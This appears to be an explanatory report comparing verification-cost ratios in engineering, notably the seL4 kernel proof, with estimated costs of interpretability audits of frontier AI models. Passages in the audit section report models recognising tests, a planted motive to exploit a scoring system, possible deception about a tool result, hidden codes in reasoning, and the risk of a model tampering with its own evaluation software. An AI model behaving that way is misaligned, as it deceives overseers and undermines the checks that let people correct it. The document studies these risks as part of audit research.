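# Verification costs in safety-critical engineering as a benchmark for AI audit costs

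## How verification cost is measured

Verification is the work of showing, by testing, review, analysis or proof, that a product meets its stated requirements. In some fields it takes up a large part of the development budget. Companies that make aircraft software or new drugs spend heavily on it, as did the researchers who wrote a mathematical proof of correctness for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. AI developers may come to face similar costs. Judging whether an audit of a frontier AI model is expensive, relative to the cost of building the model, by the standards of other dangerous technologies requires published cost figures from several fields. Those figures often measure different things under the same name.

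A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer creates it in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers using very large amounts of data, so programmers do not write its behaviour line by line. An audit is a structured examination of a product, usually by people outside the team that built it. Auditors can examine an AI model's outputs alone, by posing test questions and grading the answers. Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model, and an interpretability audit examines these as well as the outputs to find dangerous or deceptive behaviour. Certification, which is separate from an audit, is an authority's formal acceptance, based on the evidence submitted, that people may use the product.

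Validation, which is easily confused with verification, means checking whether the stated requirements were the right ones. In *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, Quinn Dougherty, a proof engineer (someone who writes machine-checked proofs about software), separates the gap between a program and its specification from the gap between the specification and the world. A proof closes only the first. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives examples from security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved correct. One defect that survived proof was an encoder that worked for only one of its parameter sets. Elsewhere, the paper describes a proof that was sound although nobody had specified the property that mattered. The distinction affects cost accounting because a verification budget may or may not include the labour of working out the requirements. Verification and validation are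 hard to separate in an audit for deception, since no one has an exact specification of "not deceptive" and deciding what to look for is a good part of the job.

### Burden, share and surcharge

Let *D* be the cost of building a product without verification, and *V* the cost of verifying it. Published figures mix up three ratios:

- The verification burden is *b* = *V*/*D*, the cost of verification per dollar of building.
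- The verification share is *s* = *V*/(*D* + *V*), the part of the total bill that goes to verification.
- The surcharge, *c*, is the extra cost of meeting a standard, divided by the cost of building the same product to ordinary commercial quality.

Burden and share can each be calculated from the other. Dividing the top and bottom of the share by *D* gives *s* = *b*/(1 + *b*), and solving for *b* gives *b* = *s*/(1 − *s*). A share of 75% is therefore a burden of 0.75/0.25 = 3, or three dollars of verification for every dollar of building. Reading that 75% as a burden would understate the cost of verification by a factor of four. The mistake hardly matters at small values (a burden of 5% is a share of 4.8%), but it grows quickly because the burden rises without limit as the share approaches 100%. Going from a share of 80% to one of 90% raises the burden from 4 to 9.

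Writers on avionics often put the surcharge for certified software at 25–40%, which is 20–29% of the total cost (0.25/1.25 to 0.40/1.40). That figure does not measure verification's share of the project, because ordinary software is tested too and the surcharge covers only what the standard adds to that work.

Suppose testing makes up a share *s*₀ of an ordinary product's cost, and the standard adds only verification. Then the verification share of the certified product is *s* = (*c* + *s*₀)/(1 + *c*). If the ordinary product costs 100, of which 30 is testing, a surcharge of *c* = 25% raises the total to 125 and verification to 55, which is 44%. The values of *s*₀ below are illustrations, not measurements.

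| Surcharge | Share if ordinary product has no testing | Share if 30% of its cost is testing | Share if 50% of its cost is testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 44% | 60% |
| 40% | 29% | 50% | 64% |

So one author can report a 25% surcharge and another a 60% share for the same project. The formula also depends on *D* staying constant. If a standard forces a simpler and slower design, or more paperwork during design, some of the surcharge is not for verification, and the error is then in the opposite direction.

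AI researchers call their version of this surcharge the alignment tax. It is what a developer gives up in money, time or performance to make an AI system safe rather than merely capable. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the AI safety forum LessWrong, describes a range from no tax, where the safe system loses nothing and there is no reason to deploy the unsafe one, to a maximum tax, where the safe system loses all its performance. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides the tax into a performance tax, a development tax (researchers' time, computing, pay for human feedback) and a time-to-deployment tax. An interpretability audit would fall mostly under the last two. It would affect performance only if the findings led the developer to retrain or restrict the model.

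Leike measures lost performance by how much extra computing the safer model needs when answering to win that performance back. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of all tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but by the rule of the first example it should be 30%. Out of 100 tasks, 90 take one attempt and ten take four, which makes 130 attempts instead of 100. The 40% counts all four attempts on each hard task, though only three of them are extra.

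### The cost base

Each of these ratios depends on its cost base, the spending against which verification is compared, and authors have some freedom in choosing it. For an AI model, the cost base could be the final training run, that run plus the experiments that led up to it, or all of the developer's research and development. A hypothetical $20 million audit would be 20% of a $100 million final run but 4% of $500 million in research and development. Both percentages are correct, but only one is comparable with a figure from another field, depending on what that figure's cost base includes.

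Leike gives a hypothetical example in which the alignment work on a new system takes computing worth 1% of the system's development cost, and doing this work with a safer but weaker AI assistant carries a tax of 1,000%. The tax raises the cost of the work to 11% of the development cost, so even a tenfold surcharge adds only 10% of that cost.

Leike also offers one of the few numerical guesses. The total development cost of InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model trained with human feedback to follow instructions, was probably about 5–20% of GPT-3's. This percentage is a burden, and the equivalent shares of the combined cost are 5–17%. Leike calls the guess "pretty rough", and it is not an estimate of audit cost, because it covers the whole effort to improve the model's behaviour, of which checking the result was one step. Most of the expense did not depend on the size of the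 model, so the same work on a model ten times larger would have been a far smaller percentage of that model's development cost.

The burden, or testing cost divided by building cost, also depends on how failed projects are counted. Suppose a firm starts five products, spends 10 on building and 10 on testing each, and only one passes. The burden is 1 for the successful product and 1 for the whole portfolio (50 over 50). But because the firm spent 50 on testing to get one product it could sell, an analyst might divide that 50 by the 10 spent building that product and get a burden of 5. This counts the failed products' testing costs but not their building costs, a choice that a headline figure doesn't show.

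The same issue arises on a smaller scale when AI systems write proofs. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of proof tasks for systems software in the Rust programming language, reports that one configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5 proved 56% of tasks at an average cost of $0.52 per task. If that average includes failed attempts, each finished proof cost about $0.93. In another run, a single task cost more than $500 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which did not prove the main property.

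### One-off and recurring cost

A verification cost can arise once or recur each time the product changes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives the standard cautionary example of a recurring cost, in which re-verifying the seL4 kernel took around a person-year after its team added one feature. Measurements taken at first release leave out recurring costs.

Over a product's life, the verification burden is (*V*₁ + *nV*ᵣ)/(*D*₁ + *nD*ᵣ), where *V* is verification cost, *D* is development cost, the subscript 1 marks the first version, r marks an update, and *n* is the number of updates. As *n* grows, the first version's costs matter less and the burden approaches *V*ᵣ/*D*ᵣ. Suppose the first version costs 10 to build and 30 to verify, and each update costs 2 to write and 1 to re-verify. The burden is 3 at launch and falls to 1 after twenty updates, when both totals are 50.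 It would rise instead if re-verifying each update cost more than 6.

Upfront spending can also reduce recurring costs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to prove the correctness of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, at the level of its compiled machine code. Any change to the source can shift addresses and instructions throughout the compiled file and break proofs everywhere. They report that an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours each time, and that they had the agents build tools to make later repairs easier. These were mostly modest changes to an existing kernel, so the comparison with seL4's person-year is imperfect, but it shows that automating repairs can greatly reduce the recurring cost.

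For frontier models, the split between one-off and recurring costs is uncertain. Training a new model changes all of the weights at once, so an audit of the old model's internals does not simply carry over, though tools and skills do to some extent. Leike says that OpenAI's alignment pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3 and that, with the infrastructure in place, a pretty good model later took three. He adds that this trend is not reliable, because more capable models will at some point need different techniques, and a cost that looked one-off will recur.

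### Delay as a cost

Verification takes time as well as money. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) rates AI systems separately on performance, cost and date, so a safe system that is cheap and capable can still be uncompetitive if it arrives late. Leike points out that every day of delay has an opportunity cost if customers would have paid to use the unaligned model.

Including the cost of delay can change the ratio of audit cost to build cost more than any item in the audit budget. For example, a model might cost 100 to build and 20 to audit, and earn a margin of 10 a month. If the audit delays release by six months and the developer never recovers those sales, the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If the sales are only postponed by six months, the developer loses only the time value of the money, which is much less. Which case applies depends on competition. A developer can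 permanently lose sales to a rival's newer model, whereas a patent holder with a long monopoly loses less, though the patent term usually keeps running during the delay.

Delay also depends on scheduling. An audit that runs alongside training and finishes with it costs the same in salaries as one that starts afterwards, but it does not delay the release. A cost estimate that includes delay therefore reflects how a company organises its work as well as how difficult the verification is. Most published burdens and shares leave delay out, so estimates that include it should be adjusted before the two are compared.

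### Why few figures exist for machine-written proofs

Proof is the strictest form of verification, and AI systems have begun to write proofs, which in principle makes the cost of proof easy to record. Dougherty, who also writes the newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), has asked researchers who publish machine-written proofs to report the verification burden. This is the cost of proving a program correct divided by the cost of writing it with least-effort quality checks. If an AI agent uses 100 tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) on the program and 1,000 on the proof, the burden is 10. The denominator includes a little testing, so it is slightly larger than *D* above.

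Dougherty wants papers to report the tokens or cash spent on writing a program and on proving it correct, including failed proof attempts, along with the spread across tasks and details of the model and tools. The request is motivated by AI control, a research programme on keeping untrusted AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. AI control usually assumes that the defenders can use less computing than the system they are guarding against. Proving a program correct usually takes more computing than writing it, so a plan that relies on proofs breaks this assumption unless the proof burden (the effort of proving relative to writing) is low or the proofs cover only a few critical components. Without data, planners can only guess whether the burden is low enough. The spread matters because Dougherty expects burdens to differ by a factor of roughly three to ten within one application area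 and by ten to a hundred between areas. These figures are a practitioner's intuition, and Dougherty has taken measurements only on toy problems.

Few projects have usable numbers for both building and proving, though seL4 is one that does. When people wrote the proofs, estimates came from project managers' experience. Newer benchmarks often run building and proving as separate stages but don't log the tokens used for each. Dougherty lists FVAPPS, a benchmark Dougherty's own team made, among those that could have reported a burden but did not. Other projects start from existing code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did 102 days of work to verify an existing teaching kernel, including building the proof framework, but there is no figure for building the kernel to compare that with.

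Building and proving are also hard to separate. According to *The Prover Is the Judge*, much of the work lies in formulating contracts and invariants and in choosing data representations that are easy to prove things about. Choosing a data representation is a design decision, so its cost could be counted as either development or verification.

Authors who lack cost data tend to count lines instead. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) illustrates the high cost of proof with a 13:1 ratio of proof to implementation for CertiKOS, another verified kernel. Line counts are a poor measure of cost. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has a little over five lines of correctness proof per line of compiler. seL4 has about 23 lines of proof per line of code, but the ratio in person-years is about five. The xv6 proof runs to 1.6 million lines for a kernel of 6,657, or about 240 to one, yet it took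 a few months, while seL4's took some 20 person-years. Part of the reason is that the agents wrote long, specialised proofs that spell out each step. A human team would have found these too tedious to write, but the computer checks them faster.

Cheaper proofs need not mean a lower burden, either. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that for most systems, bugs have been expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and that AI will reverse this by making proofs cheaper. He may well be right about the absolute cost. But AI also makes code cheaper to write, and if *V* and *D* both fall tenfold, the burden stays the same.

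## What an interpretability audit of a frontier model costs

No one seems to have published the full cost of an interpretability audit of a frontier model. Developers have published costs for parts of one, mainly computing and storage. These parts range from about 0.01% to 15% of the computing needed to train the model.

An interpretability audit examines the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The auditor records activations on a large body of text and trains a second, simpler network to break them into parts that a person can understand. The auditor then labels the parts, investigates the suspicious ones and reports the findings. Nearly all published cost figures are for recording the activations and training the second network.

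### Recording activations

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, describes recording one layer of the language model Kimi K2 Thinking on 3 billion tokens of text. The model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The recording took ten machines with eight GPUs each about six hours, or 480 GPU-hours, and produced about 33 TB of compressed data.

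The low cost depended on engineering skill. Goodfire modified the software that normally serves a model to its users so that it copied out activations without delaying the model. Each machine then processed 14,000 tokens a second. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week, nearly 30 times as long.

Recording a model's activations takes much less computing than training it. The developer runs the model forwards once over the text, while training also needs a backward pass and takes about three times as much computing per token. Recording *t* tokens therefore takes roughly *t*/(3*T*) of the computing used to train on *T* tokens. For an assumed *T* of 10 trillion, recording 3 billion tokens takes 0.01% of the training computation. Goodfire's overhead may have been several times higher, but it would still be a small fraction of a percent.

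Storage grows with the number of sites in the model that the auditor records. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) built interpretability tools for Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, and recorded three sites in each layer. In the 9-billion-parameter version, recording 8 billion tokens at one site took about 100 TiB. That model has 42 layers, so all its sites come to about 12 PiB, and the whole project stored about 20 PiB. The team kept the data because storing it for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating it once.

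These figures come to about 14 kB per token per site for the 9-billion-parameter model and 11 kB, after compression, for Kimi K2 Thinking, which is over a hundred times larger. The amount of data depends on the length of the activation vector, which grows much more slowly than the number of parameters, so storing activations from a few layers of a frontier model is not much of an obstacle.

### Training the autoencoder

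Single numbers in an activation are hard to read because each one usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a very long list of learned features, many of which turn out to match a recognisable concept. Its encoder turns an activation *x*, a list of *n* numbers, into

*f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ),

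a list of *M* numbers, where *M* is much larger than *n* and the function σ sets small values to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the activation, *x̂* = *W*d*f* + *b*d. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₀,

where ‖*f*‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in *f*. A large λ gives short descriptions that are easier to read but lose more information.

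Lieberum and colleagues point out that there is no agreed measure of which value of λ is best, so they trained several autoencoders with different values at each site. Their main release has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting variants, with more than 30 million features between them.

Training one autoencoder takes little computing compared with training the model. A typical autoencoder for the 9-billion-parameter model has 131,072 features and about 0.9 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the model. Lieberum and colleagues trained it on 8 billion tokens. They report 45 milliseconds for each batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPU chips, so training takes about a day. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. If the model was trained on 10 trillion tokens (again an assumption), the autoencoder was trained on 0.08% as many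 tokens and needed about 0.008% as much computing.

The full suite took far more computing. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement of the same release, puts it at about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B. That is enough to train nearly 1,900 autoencoders of the size just described, and the release contains over 2,000 of various sizes, so the two estimates roughly agree. Lieberum and colleagues instead put it at over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Since both percentages describe the same work, they imply that training Gemma 2 9B took at least a third more computing than training GPT-3.

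The 15% would be lower if DeepMind had included in the denominator the compute that a larger model used to generate training labels for Gemma 2 9B. The numerator also includes autoencoders for two other models, covering every layer of a 2-billion-parameter model and three layers of a 27-billion-parameter one. If all three models had trained on the same amount of text, the suite would have used about 3.5% as much compute as their combined training. That percentage understates the compute needed to cover all three models fully, because the suite leaves most of the largest model uncovered. DeepMind also doesn't say whether the 15% includes trial runs.

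Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the tools to every layer of the Gemma 3 family, which has five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as its predecessor, and trained more than a trillion parameters. DeepMind gave no compute figure this time, and the storage figure is no substitute because a team can train many autoencoders on the same recordings.

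Following a computation through a model takes more computing than reading one layer at a time. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) explains that a tool spanning layers needs weights for every pair of layers, so the computing required by a naive approach grows with the square of the number of layers. The team cut this to roughly linear growth with a more efficient method of calculation, and saved time by starting the multi-layer tools from finished single-layer ones. Even so, they trained tools that link all layers only for the two smallest models, and built versions that span four layers for the others. A complete multi-layer suite for a frontier model would be a much larger project than either release.

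### Labelling and reading the features

An autoencoder's features are unlabeled, so someone has to work out what each one responds to. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes interpretability as a laborious process that needs careful analysis by a human specialist, which is impossible for every feature in a large suite. At an assumed five minutes each, 30 million features would take 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 person-years.

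Developers therefore automate the work. McDougall and colleagues show a language model passages that activate a feature and passages that don't, and the model writes an explanation of the feature. They then give a model the explanation and a shuffled set of passages, and score the explanation by how accurately the model identifies the passages that activate the feature. Assuming each label takes 10,000 tokens at $1 per million, labelling 30 million features would cost $300,000. An explanation can pass this test and still be too vague to show whether a feature matters for safety, so people still have to examine the interesting features.

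*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that avoids the labelling step. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under audit. One copy writes a text description of an activation, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The auditor reads these descriptions directly.

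Saving labour this way takes more computing. For Gemma 3 27B, the tool's main training stage took 1.5 days on two eight-GPU machines, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting a preparatory stage. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 million GPU-hours if each GPU did 400 trillion useful operations a second. On those assumptions, the tool's main training stage used about 0.05% as much GPU time as training the model would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the method "may be prohibitively compute- and time-intensive at frontier scale", although they did train such a tool for Anthropic's frontier model Claude Opus 4.6.

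Using the tool also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Reading a 10,000-token transcript in full would take 5 million tokens of output, and the team considers anything longer impractical. To look for signs that the model knew it was being tested, the team sampled 50 tokens per transcript, which cuts the output to 25,000 tokens. But sampling can miss such signs. In a test where the model might resort to blackmail, the tool detected awareness of the test less often than the model openly wrote about it, apparently because the relevant passage was a small part of a long response.

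The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about a dynasty, for example, the tool might mention a king who does not appear in the text. The team trusts broad themes more than details, gives more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and checks important findings by other methods. This checking takes skill, and the team does not report its cost.

Spending more on tools doesn't necessarily make an audit better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents look for the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve the success rate in any configuration. Their features picked out individual quirks, such as a habit of adding chocolate to recipes, but missed the motive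 behind them. Agents that could search the text from the first stage of training did well with search alone, because that text included the documents describing the scoring flaws. This was one artificial case with one planted motive, but it suggests that an auditor with access to the training data should try a cheap text search before paying for autoencoders at every layer.

### What Anthropic did before releasing Claude Opus 4.6

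Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes one developer's interpretability work in practice. Anthropic trained one sparse autoencoder at a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, on a snapshot from late in training, and checked that it stayed accurate on other snapshots. Researchers then looked for features that matched a prepared list of concepts, including deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and monitored those features on a fraction of the training transcripts. Claude then picked out the notable ones from the flagged transcripts.

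An auditor who starts from a list of concepts avoids the cost of labelling millions of features but finds mainly what is already on the list. Anthropic partly made up for this limitation by manually inspecting the features whose activity changed most between snapshots and using a version of Claude fine-tuned to describe activations in words.

One investigation shows what takes up the specialists' time. A tool gave the model 492 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer was 491, but the model reported that the tool had given 491. Features related to deception were active, so the model might have meant to deceive. The researchers traced which features had caused the answer and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this outweighed the tool's result. The deception features became active only after the answer. Anthropic concluded that the model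 had not set out to deceive, although it then internally represented its own answer as misleading.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most methods for tracing computations explain a single output token, and behaviour that develops over a long response is much harder to isolate. The labour an audit requires therefore depends on the number and length of the suspicious episodes it finds, as well as on the size of the model.

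Anthropic describes these methods but does not report the GPU-hours or staff time they took. It gives durations only for outside testers, who studied the model's behaviour and not its internals. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early snapshot for three working days. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, received one snapshot on 24 January and another on 26 January. Apollo saw frequent signs that the model recognised the tests, judged that better experiments would take a significant amount of time, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic had published the system card by 6 February.

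Calendar time seems to have been scarcer than money. Anthropic checked Opus 4.6's written reasoning for hidden codes on a snapshot from before the final version, and did not repeat the test because that would have taken too many resources. Under time pressure, it also used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the evaluation software. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could interfere with the software meant to measure it, but thought the risk was not significant in this case. Using the model under audit to automate the audit saves labour but weakens the evidence.

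Some tools carry over from one snapshot to the next, which keeps the recurring cost down. Anthropic's autoencoder carried over, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study it carefully. McDougall and colleagues adapted their autoencoders to the chat versions of Gemma 3 by further training instead of training new ones. But *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that the meaning of internal representations can shift between training checkpoints, so an auditor has to recheck old labels.

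### One training run or all research

The percentages so far are relative to one final training run. Multiplying them by *φ*, that run's share of all research compute, converts them to percentages of that total. Developers rarely publish *φ*, and Google DeepMind gives no figure for Gemma 2. The table below assumes *φ* is one-fifth. Gemma Scope's 15% would become 7.5% if *φ* were one-half and 1.5% if it were one-tenth.

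| Work | Published cost | Against one training run | Against all research compute (*φ* = 1/5, assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking (Goodfire) | 480 GPU-hours, 33 TB | 0.01% (calculated) | 0.002% |
| One sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B (Lieberum and colleagues) | 45 ms per batch on eight chips | 0.008% (calculated) | 0.002% |
| One natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | 576 GPU-hours | 0.05% (calculated) | 0.01% |
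| Gemma Scope, all autoencoders (Google DeepMind) | 15% of the Gemma 2 9B run, 20 PiB | 15% (published) | 3% |
| Gemma Scope 2, all tools (Google DeepMind) | 110 PB | no figure | no figure |

As with failed products, the wider base is fair only if the audit's own failed experiments count too.

It is also unclear whether the 15% share would hold for a frontier model. Suppose a model has 100 times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B and activation lists three times as long. An autoencoder with the same number of features would cost three times as much to train, but the model would cost 100 times as much, so the same number of autoencoders would cost about 0.5% as much as the training run. The share would stay at 15% only if auditors used about 33 times as much computing on extra features, text or layers. Goodfire finds that larger models need more data, with billions of tokens for Kimi K2 Thinking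 against tens of millions for small models. It is unknown how much this would offset the drop in share, so 15% may well be too high.

### Estimates for a frontier model

The estimates below are for a hypothetical model with a final training run that cost $100 million and total research compute that cost $500 million. They exclude storage and any cost of delay, and assume staff cost $500,000 per person-year.

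The low estimate is close to current practice. It covers recording one layer, training one sparse and one natural language autoencoder, and having five specialists work on the results for a month. The computing comes to 0.07% of the run, so most of the cost is salaries. The middle estimate uses DeepMind's 15% figure without adjustment and adds a year of work by 20 people, the number of authors on the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The high estimate doubles the computing to allow for tools that span layers and uses 100 person-years. Both of these figures are guesses.

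Salaries do not rise in proportion to the size of the run. If the run cost $1 billion and the computing percentages and staffing stayed the same, the audit's cost would fall to about 0.1% of the run's cost in the low case, 16% in the middle case and 35% in the high case.

None of these sums would buy an audit that could rule out dangerous or deceptive behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that it is hard to tell whether a mechanism researchers have found is the only one producing a behaviour, and that there is a clear gap between explaining a model and guaranteeing its safety. It treats these as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. Until researchers solve them, the high estimate is the cost of a more thorough search, and certainty could cost more.

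| Estimate | What the audit covers | Computing | Staff | Burden on one run | Burden on all research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One layer, samples of transcripts | $0.07 million (calculated from measurements on other models) | $0.2 million (assumed) | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| Middle | Sparse autoencoders at every layer | $15 million (measured on Gemma 2 9B, assumed to hold here) | $10 million (assumed) | 25% | 5% |
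| High | Every layer, plus tools that span layers | $30 million (assumed) | $50 million (assumed) | 80% | 16% |

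## The cost of proving the seL4 kernel correct

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible and leaves jobs such as driving the network card to ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Researchers at NICTA, an institute funded by the Australian government, wrote it and proved it correct with partners. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported separately the person-years spent on the kernel and on the proof, so its verification burden can be calculated from effort instead of line counts.

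### What the proof covers

The team proved functional correctness, meaning that the C code does only what the kernel's specification allows. The specification describes the kernel's operations in 4,900 lines written for Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step. The proof covers any behaviour by programs running on the kernel, including malicious behaviour. If its assumptions hold, no input can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow its buffers.

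The 2009 proof assumed the correctness of the compiler that turns C into machine code, the assembly code, the hardware, the handling of the processor's caches and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, excludes those 1,200 lines and counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines as verified. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later work that removed the need to trust the compiler by using automatic tools to check the machine code against the C. The hardware model still leaves out caches and timing, so the proof does not rule out an attacker learning secrets by measuring how long operations take.

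The proof also cannot show that the specification describes what users want. In 2009 Klein and colleagues conceded that a cynic could call it a proof that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They replied that the specification is easier to reason about because it uses simpler concepts and is a third the size of the C code when both are written in Isabelle's notation. They added that the proof rules out whole classes of bugs.

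In a US military research programme, Boeing ran the mission computer of an autonomous helicopter on seL4. Professional attackers began with full control of a Linux system running on top of the kernel and could not break out of it, although they had succeeded against earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. In their later review, Klein and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumptions are realistic, but do not claim that it proves security.

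### Refinement and invariants

The team split the proof in two by putting an intermediate description, the executable specification, between the abstract specification and the C code. For example, the abstract specification allows the scheduler, which chooses the program thread that runs next, to pick any thread that is ready, or to idle. In the executable specification, the scheduler searches the queues from the highest priority downwards and takes the first thread that can run. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays. Programmers first wrote this design as a prototype in Haskell, a high-level language. A tool translated the prototype into Isabelle, and the programmers rewrote it in C by hand.

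In the design proof, the team showed that the executable specification refines the abstract one, meaning that it allows only behavior that the abstract one also allows. In the code proof, they showed that the C code refines the executable specification. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

To prove refinement, the team defined a relation *R* that pairs each state *s* of the more detailed system with a matching state *σ* of the more abstract one. They then showed that for every step the detailed system can take,

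if *R*(*σ*, *s*) and *s* → *s*′, then there is a *σ*′ such that *σ* → *σ*′ and *R*(*σ*′, *s*′).

If the two systems start in matching states, this rule keeps them matched after every step, so every run of the detailed system corresponds to a run that the abstract one allows.

The rule usually fails if *s* can be any state, because real code relies on facts about the states it can reach. For instance, code may skip a check because a certain pointer is never invalid. Such facts are invariants, which hold before and after every kernel operation. The team proved more than 150 invariants, including that every back link in a doubly linked list points to the right item, and that if a reply capability (a single-use permission to answer a thread) exists, the thread it refers to is waiting for an answer.

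The design proof took 8 person-years, and about 80% of that work (roughly 6.4 person-years) went into invariants. Invariants took so much work because the team had to prove that every operation in the kernel preserves each one, including operations unrelated to it. The code proof took less than 3 person-years, largely because it needed no new invariants about the C code.

Both proofs also uncovered bugs. The design proof led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one, and about half of these corrected errors. Before the code proof began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code. The code proof found another 144. Many were typing mistakes, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. An ordinary project would have looked for such defects during testing and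 debugging.

### Person-years and the burden

Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years. About two of these went into the Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing, and two person-months went into the C code. The proof took about 20 person-years. Of these, 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into seL4 itself. In 2009 Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years.

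These figures give three burdens, each the ratio of proof work to building work. Counting all the proof work, the burden is 20/2.2, or about 9, which is what the first project of its kind took. Without the reusable tools it is 11/2.2, or 5, which is the burden once the tools existed. For the expected repeat it is 6/2.2, or about 3, a forecast by people who had just finished the work. Proof work is 90%, 83% and 73% of the total in the three cases. An AI developer that builds interpretability tools for one audit and reuses them in the next faces the same choice of whether to count the work of building them.

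The 2.2 person-years don't include the abstract specification, which took about four person-months, or the executable one, which took three. Counting both as building work would lower the burden from 9 to about 7.

People often quote a burden of 5 for seL4, but many of them get it by dividing 20 by 4. The 4 is an estimate of development effort from SLOCCount, a program that works mainly from the number of lines of code. It is not the effort the team recorded. Dividing 11 by 2.2 also gives 5, but this is a coincidence.

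| Proof work counted | Recorded building effort (2.2) | SLOCCount estimate (4) | Effort on the Pistachio kernel (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (20) | 9.1 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| seL4 only (11) | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Expected repeat (6) | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Only the first column of results gives burdens for seL4. The other two columns compare the proof with what an ordinary kernel might have cost. A team in Karlsruhe built Pistachio, an earlier microkernel in the same family, without a proof.

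In 2009 Klein and colleagues took the low cost of building the kernel as strong evidence that prototyping it in Haskell first had saved money. That may be right, but the proof also caught 144 defects that the builders would otherwise have had to find, so part of the saving may have been a cost shifted from building the kernel to proving it correct.

The surcharge is a better measure for anyone choosing between a proved kernel and an ordinary one, but estimates of it also differ. The 2009 forecast of 8 person-years for a new kernel and its proof, against SLOCCount's estimate of 4, implies a surcharge of 100%. Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's developers, puts the cost of seL4 at two to three times Pistachio's (microkerneldude, *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, 2016), a surcharge of 100–200%. In their later review, Klein and colleagues say that verification costs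 about five times as much as good ordinary engineering, a surcharge of about 400%.

Most of the gap between the two ratios comes from what each comparison includes. Heiser leaves out the one-off tools, and (11 + 2.2)/6 is 2.2, within his range. Including the tools and using SLOCCount's estimate for the ordinary kernel gives (20 + 2.2)/4, or about 5.6. Heiser adds that Pistachio's cost excludes the bug-hunting after its release, and that counting it would narrow the cost difference between the kernels.

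### Dollars per line

In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein estimates that the proof cost about $700 per line of code, counting the whole verification project of about 25 person-years, including exploratory work that the team later dropped. (Trustworthy Systems also gives 25 person-years, but for design, building and proof together.) Counting only the 12 or so person-years spent on the kernel itself, he puts the cost at under $350 per line, and he expected a repeat to cost about $230 per line.

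A cost of $700 a line over 8,700 lines implies about $240,000 per person-year. At that rate, the 2.2 person-years spent building the kernel cost about $60 a line, and adding the 11 person-years of seL4-specific proof brings the total to about $370. This agrees with Heiser's figure of less than $400 a line for designing, writing and proving the kernel, excluding the one-off tools.

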